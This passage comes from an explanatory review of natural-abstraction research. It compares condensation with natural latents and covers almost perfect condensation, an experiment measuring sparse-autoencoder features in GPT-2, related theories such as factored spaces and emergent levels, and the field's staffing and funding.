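Gillen and Chiang also show how to turn natural latents into condensations and vice versa. To turn a natural latent with error ε into a condensation, they tag it with every observable, store each observable whole under its own tag, and leave all the other latents empty. The condensation has an error of at most 2ε. This makes the uniqueness of natural latents a special case of the theorem about condensations.

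In the other direction, one can pick any group of observables in a condensation and combine every latent that serves more than one of them. The combination is a natural latent in the weak sense, so one can recover it after dropping any single observable. It is also a natural latent in the strict sense if nearly everything the group shares is in latents that serve the whole group. A single condensation can therefore contain many natural latents.

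Unlike a natural latent, which can ignore noise specific to one of the given variables, a condensation has to account for everything in them. In return, it shows how concepts of different scope fit together. Gillen and Chiang's example has 36 points on a plane, in four clusters that form two pairs. The natural condensation has a latent for the shape of all the clusters, one for the location of each pair, one for the centre of each cluster, and separate noise for each point. A model that predicts each point from all the previous ones gives the same probabilities but scores badly, because answering a question about the last point requires reading everything that went into the other 35.

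This partly answers a complaint from the 2023 review, that the mathematics lumped all redundant information into one block. Condensation divides the block by scope, but no further. A gear's speed and temperature, for example, have the same tag and count as one latent, so tracking two mixtures of them scores as well as tracking them separately. Separating them would require a given variable that reveals only one of them, such as a thermometer reading.

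The two theories share their most important assumption. As Demski explains in a follow-up, *Condensation & Relevance* (2026), both start from agreement about a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and try to derive agreement about abstract concepts. Both therefore depend on how someone chose those variables. Both also ignore how much computation is involved. Demski's clerks can follow any instructions in the notebooks, however laborious, so a notebook full of one-way permutations would score as well as a readable one.

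Demski also finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial. If the clerk could decide which notebooks to fetch, the system that requires the least reading would again be one compressed answer per question, with no shared concepts. Penalizing shelf space as well as reading would bring shared concepts back, but make the theory messier.

Perfect condensations are rare, and some systems don't have even an approximate one. One example is two fair coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they differ. Any two of the three variables are independent, so a latent that each of them determines must be constant. A perfect condensation would then have to store the three variables separately, which takes 3 bits, although together they contain only 2.

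### Almost perfect condensation

Noise is the more common obstacle. One roll of a die reveals little about its bias, so the bias can't be part of a perfect condensation of single rolls. *Research directions in condensation* (2026), a survey of open problems, describes a looser standard called *almost perfect condensation*. Any sufficiently large set of the observations a latent serves must nearly determine that latent, given the latents above it, but a single observation doesn't have to. The independence conditions need to hold only approximately.

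The survey's example uses a bag of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of one roll each of two different dice. If every die contributes to many observations, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones, the biases form an almost perfect condensation.

According to the survey, if two almost perfect condensations are also "well separated" (no two latents in a model have nearly the same tag), their latents should pair off one to one, with each latent nearly determining its partner. Without good separation, a few of Bob's latents together still nearly determine each of Alice's. The survey explains these results informally without proving them. In a talk on 2 September 2026, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat reported a proof that two such models are approximately isomorphic under "some natural information-theoretic hypotheses".

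A random walk shows how translation can work without a one-to-one match between concepts. At each step, a walker moves one place left or right at random. One can condense the walk by storing the position at some middle time, then the positions near the middle of each half, and so on. If Alice and Bob choose different times, none of Alice's stored positions has an exact counterpart among Bob's, but a few of Bob's are enough to estimate each of hers well. The choice of concepts in this example is close to arbitrary, which bears on Wentworth's prediction that natural abstractions form a discrete set.

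Everyday scenes may be harder. Suppose the given variables are the colours of points in a picture of a tree, and one latent describes the tree's overall shape while another describes a single branch. Determining the overall shape requires colours from all over the tree, including the area around the branch. But keeping the two concepts separate requires being able to work out the overall shape without that area. Both are possible if the tree is much bigger than the branch, but they conflict if the branch is half the tree. According to the survey, many visual scenes probably won't meet its standard for this kind of reason, which is a serious limitation for a theory of everyday concepts.

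### A first measurement

As far as Kirchner knew, no one had computed the score on real data before. Kirchner ran short windows of text through a language model and extracted yes/no features from its activations. Each feature's tag was the set of word positions it correlated with. Kirchner then compared three ways of finding features: sparse autoencoders, which look for features that are rarely active; principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions of greatest variation; and random directions.

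On artificial data with seven hidden concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It did best when its features were active 15% of the time, the true rate. It also came first on the openings of 50,000 children's stories, where its top feature detected "once upon a time there was a".

PCA won on a task where the model, GPT-2 small, had to store which of 50 words came first. Identifying the word takes 5.6 bits, and each method could use only four features. Each autoencoder feature stood for one word, so four together could carry only about 0.56 bits. Each PCA feature covered about a fifth of the words, so four could carry up to 2.9 bits. The score therefore depends on whether a method's features have the same form as the concepts in the data.

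On random passages from the web, every method came within about 0.1 bits of just storing the words. Kirchner attributes this to using positions in a random window as the given variables, since the fifth word of one passage has nothing to do with the fifth word of another. These experiments also didn't test the agreement theorem. Kirchner suggested training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts with the same tags, but left this for later.

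### Did condensation come from Wentworth's work?

Condensation looks like a theory developed in parallel with natural latents rather than derived from it. Eisenstat knew of natural latents, since his paper notes that the two have similar motivations. But he started from the cost of looking things up, while Wentworth started natural latents from what the parts of a system have in common. As late as March 2026, Gillen and Chiang wrote that nobody had yet compared the two theories mathematically. If Eisenstat had derived condensation from natural latents, his paper would have included that comparison.

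Eisenstat also disagrees philosophically with Wentworth. According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat would rather explain what different agents have in common without assuming a single correct representation. Demski points out that the mathematics doesn't reflect this difference, since it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to translation.

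Condensation returns in one respect to Wentworth's 2019 account, which defined an abstraction by the questions it can answer. A perfect condensation is optimal for every set of questions, so it doesn't matter which ones people tend to ask.

### Factored spaces and emergent levels

Two other theories often appear alongside natural latents. The 2025 edition of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety*, an annual survey of the field, lists both under natural abstractions. This grouping shows that they deal with a similar subject, but it is much weaker evidence of a connection than a shared definition or theorem would be.

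Scott Garrabrant and five co-authors developed *factored space models* to describe causes at several levels of detail at once. The usual tool, a graph with arrows between variables, works badly when one variable is a function of others, as a gas's temperature is of its molecules' velocities. A factored space instead describes the world as a combination of independent factors, and treats every variable, detailed or coarse, as a function of some of them. Two variables that share no factor are then independent whatever the factors' probabilities. The approach continues Garrabrant's earlier work on finite factored sets. The co-authors include Leon Lang, who wrote one of the formal proofs in the 2023 review, and Eisenstat. The researchers clearly know each other's work, but factored spaces and natural latents don't depend on each other.

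Fernando Rosas studies *emergent levels*, descriptions of a system that can be used without looking at its lower-level details. A level is *informationally closed* if knowing those details doesn't help predict its future once its past is known. Software is the standard example, since a programmer can predict what a program will do next without measuring voltages. *Computational closure* is a related condition on the causal states of computational mechanics. It requires the simplest machine that predicts the higher level to be a coarse version of the simplest machine that predicts the lower one.

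Rosas's criterion is close to Wentworth's 2020 definition, in which a summary predicts distant things as well as the full details do. But Rosas asks whether a summary predicts its own future, while the later theory of natural latents concerns what separate parts of a system share. Rosas draws mainly on Crutchfield and computational mechanics, a field decades older than the natural abstraction hypothesis.

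### Learning in brains and machines

*Hebbian Natural Abstractions*, a sequence of forum posts from 2022, applied the hypothesis to neuroscience. Hebbian learning strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together. In a simple and well-studied version, a neuron learns to compute the first principal component of its inputs, which is the weighted sum that varies the most. If many inputs are equally noisy measurements of one thing, such as a gear's speed, this sum is close to their average, and therefore close to the natural latent.

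The match depends on the inputs, though. If one sensor has a large private source of noise, the sum that varies the most will mostly follow that sensor, even though its noise carries no information about the other sensors. Hebbian learning picks up what varies most, which may not be the redundant information that natural latents capture. The link therefore plausibly explains how a brain could learn some natural abstractions, but gives no general guarantee that it would.

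Vanessa Kosoy called for learning theory in a comment on the 2023 review. She directs AI research at the organisation ALTER, where she leads a group working on a learning-theoretic approach to alignment.

Like the baby learning "apple", a learner needs a short list of candidate concepts. With a million candidates, about 20 well-chosen examples are enough, because each can rule out half of those that remain. A learning-theoretic version of the hypothesis would include a proof that natural abstractions give a learner such a list, and that the learner can find it in a reasonable time. The translation theorem doesn't cover examples or computing time. Wentworth and Lorell call the natural latent conditions "a first step" towards their wider aims.

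Kosoy, who has her own research programme, criticised the work in her comment rather than building on it. The theorems of 2025 and 2026 address other questions.

### Mentions, staff and money

Mentions of the hypothesis that serve only as motivation are easy to find in the alignment community. In a typical post, Kirchner writes that condensation resembles Wentworth's hypothesis but uses none of Wentworth's definitions in the experiments. Nearly all the work that makes real use of natural latents has appeared as posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

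The *Shallow review*, posted on 17 December 2025, estimated that the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time researchers were working on natural abstractions, and named Wentworth, Lorell, Eisenstat and Paul Colognese. That count includes work on condensation, so the number for natural latents alone was presumably lower. The estimate also predates the Lean proof, which attracted several new contributors.

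Funding has come from a few sources that specialise in AI safety or speculative research. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for Wentworth's 2021 project and for the fellowship that led to Harwood's critique. ARIA funded Harwood's part of the work on the conjecture. Gillen and Chiang wrote their comparison during a research residency run by two AI safety organisations, PIBBSS and Iliad. One version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper lists their LessWrong profiles and personal email addresses as contact details.

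New people also take a long time to become useful. According to the Dovetail advertisement, it takes about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how its concepts relate to the research problems, which is more than half of a ten-week fellowship. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes two earlier programmes in which participants spent most of their time getting up to speed and had little left for research.
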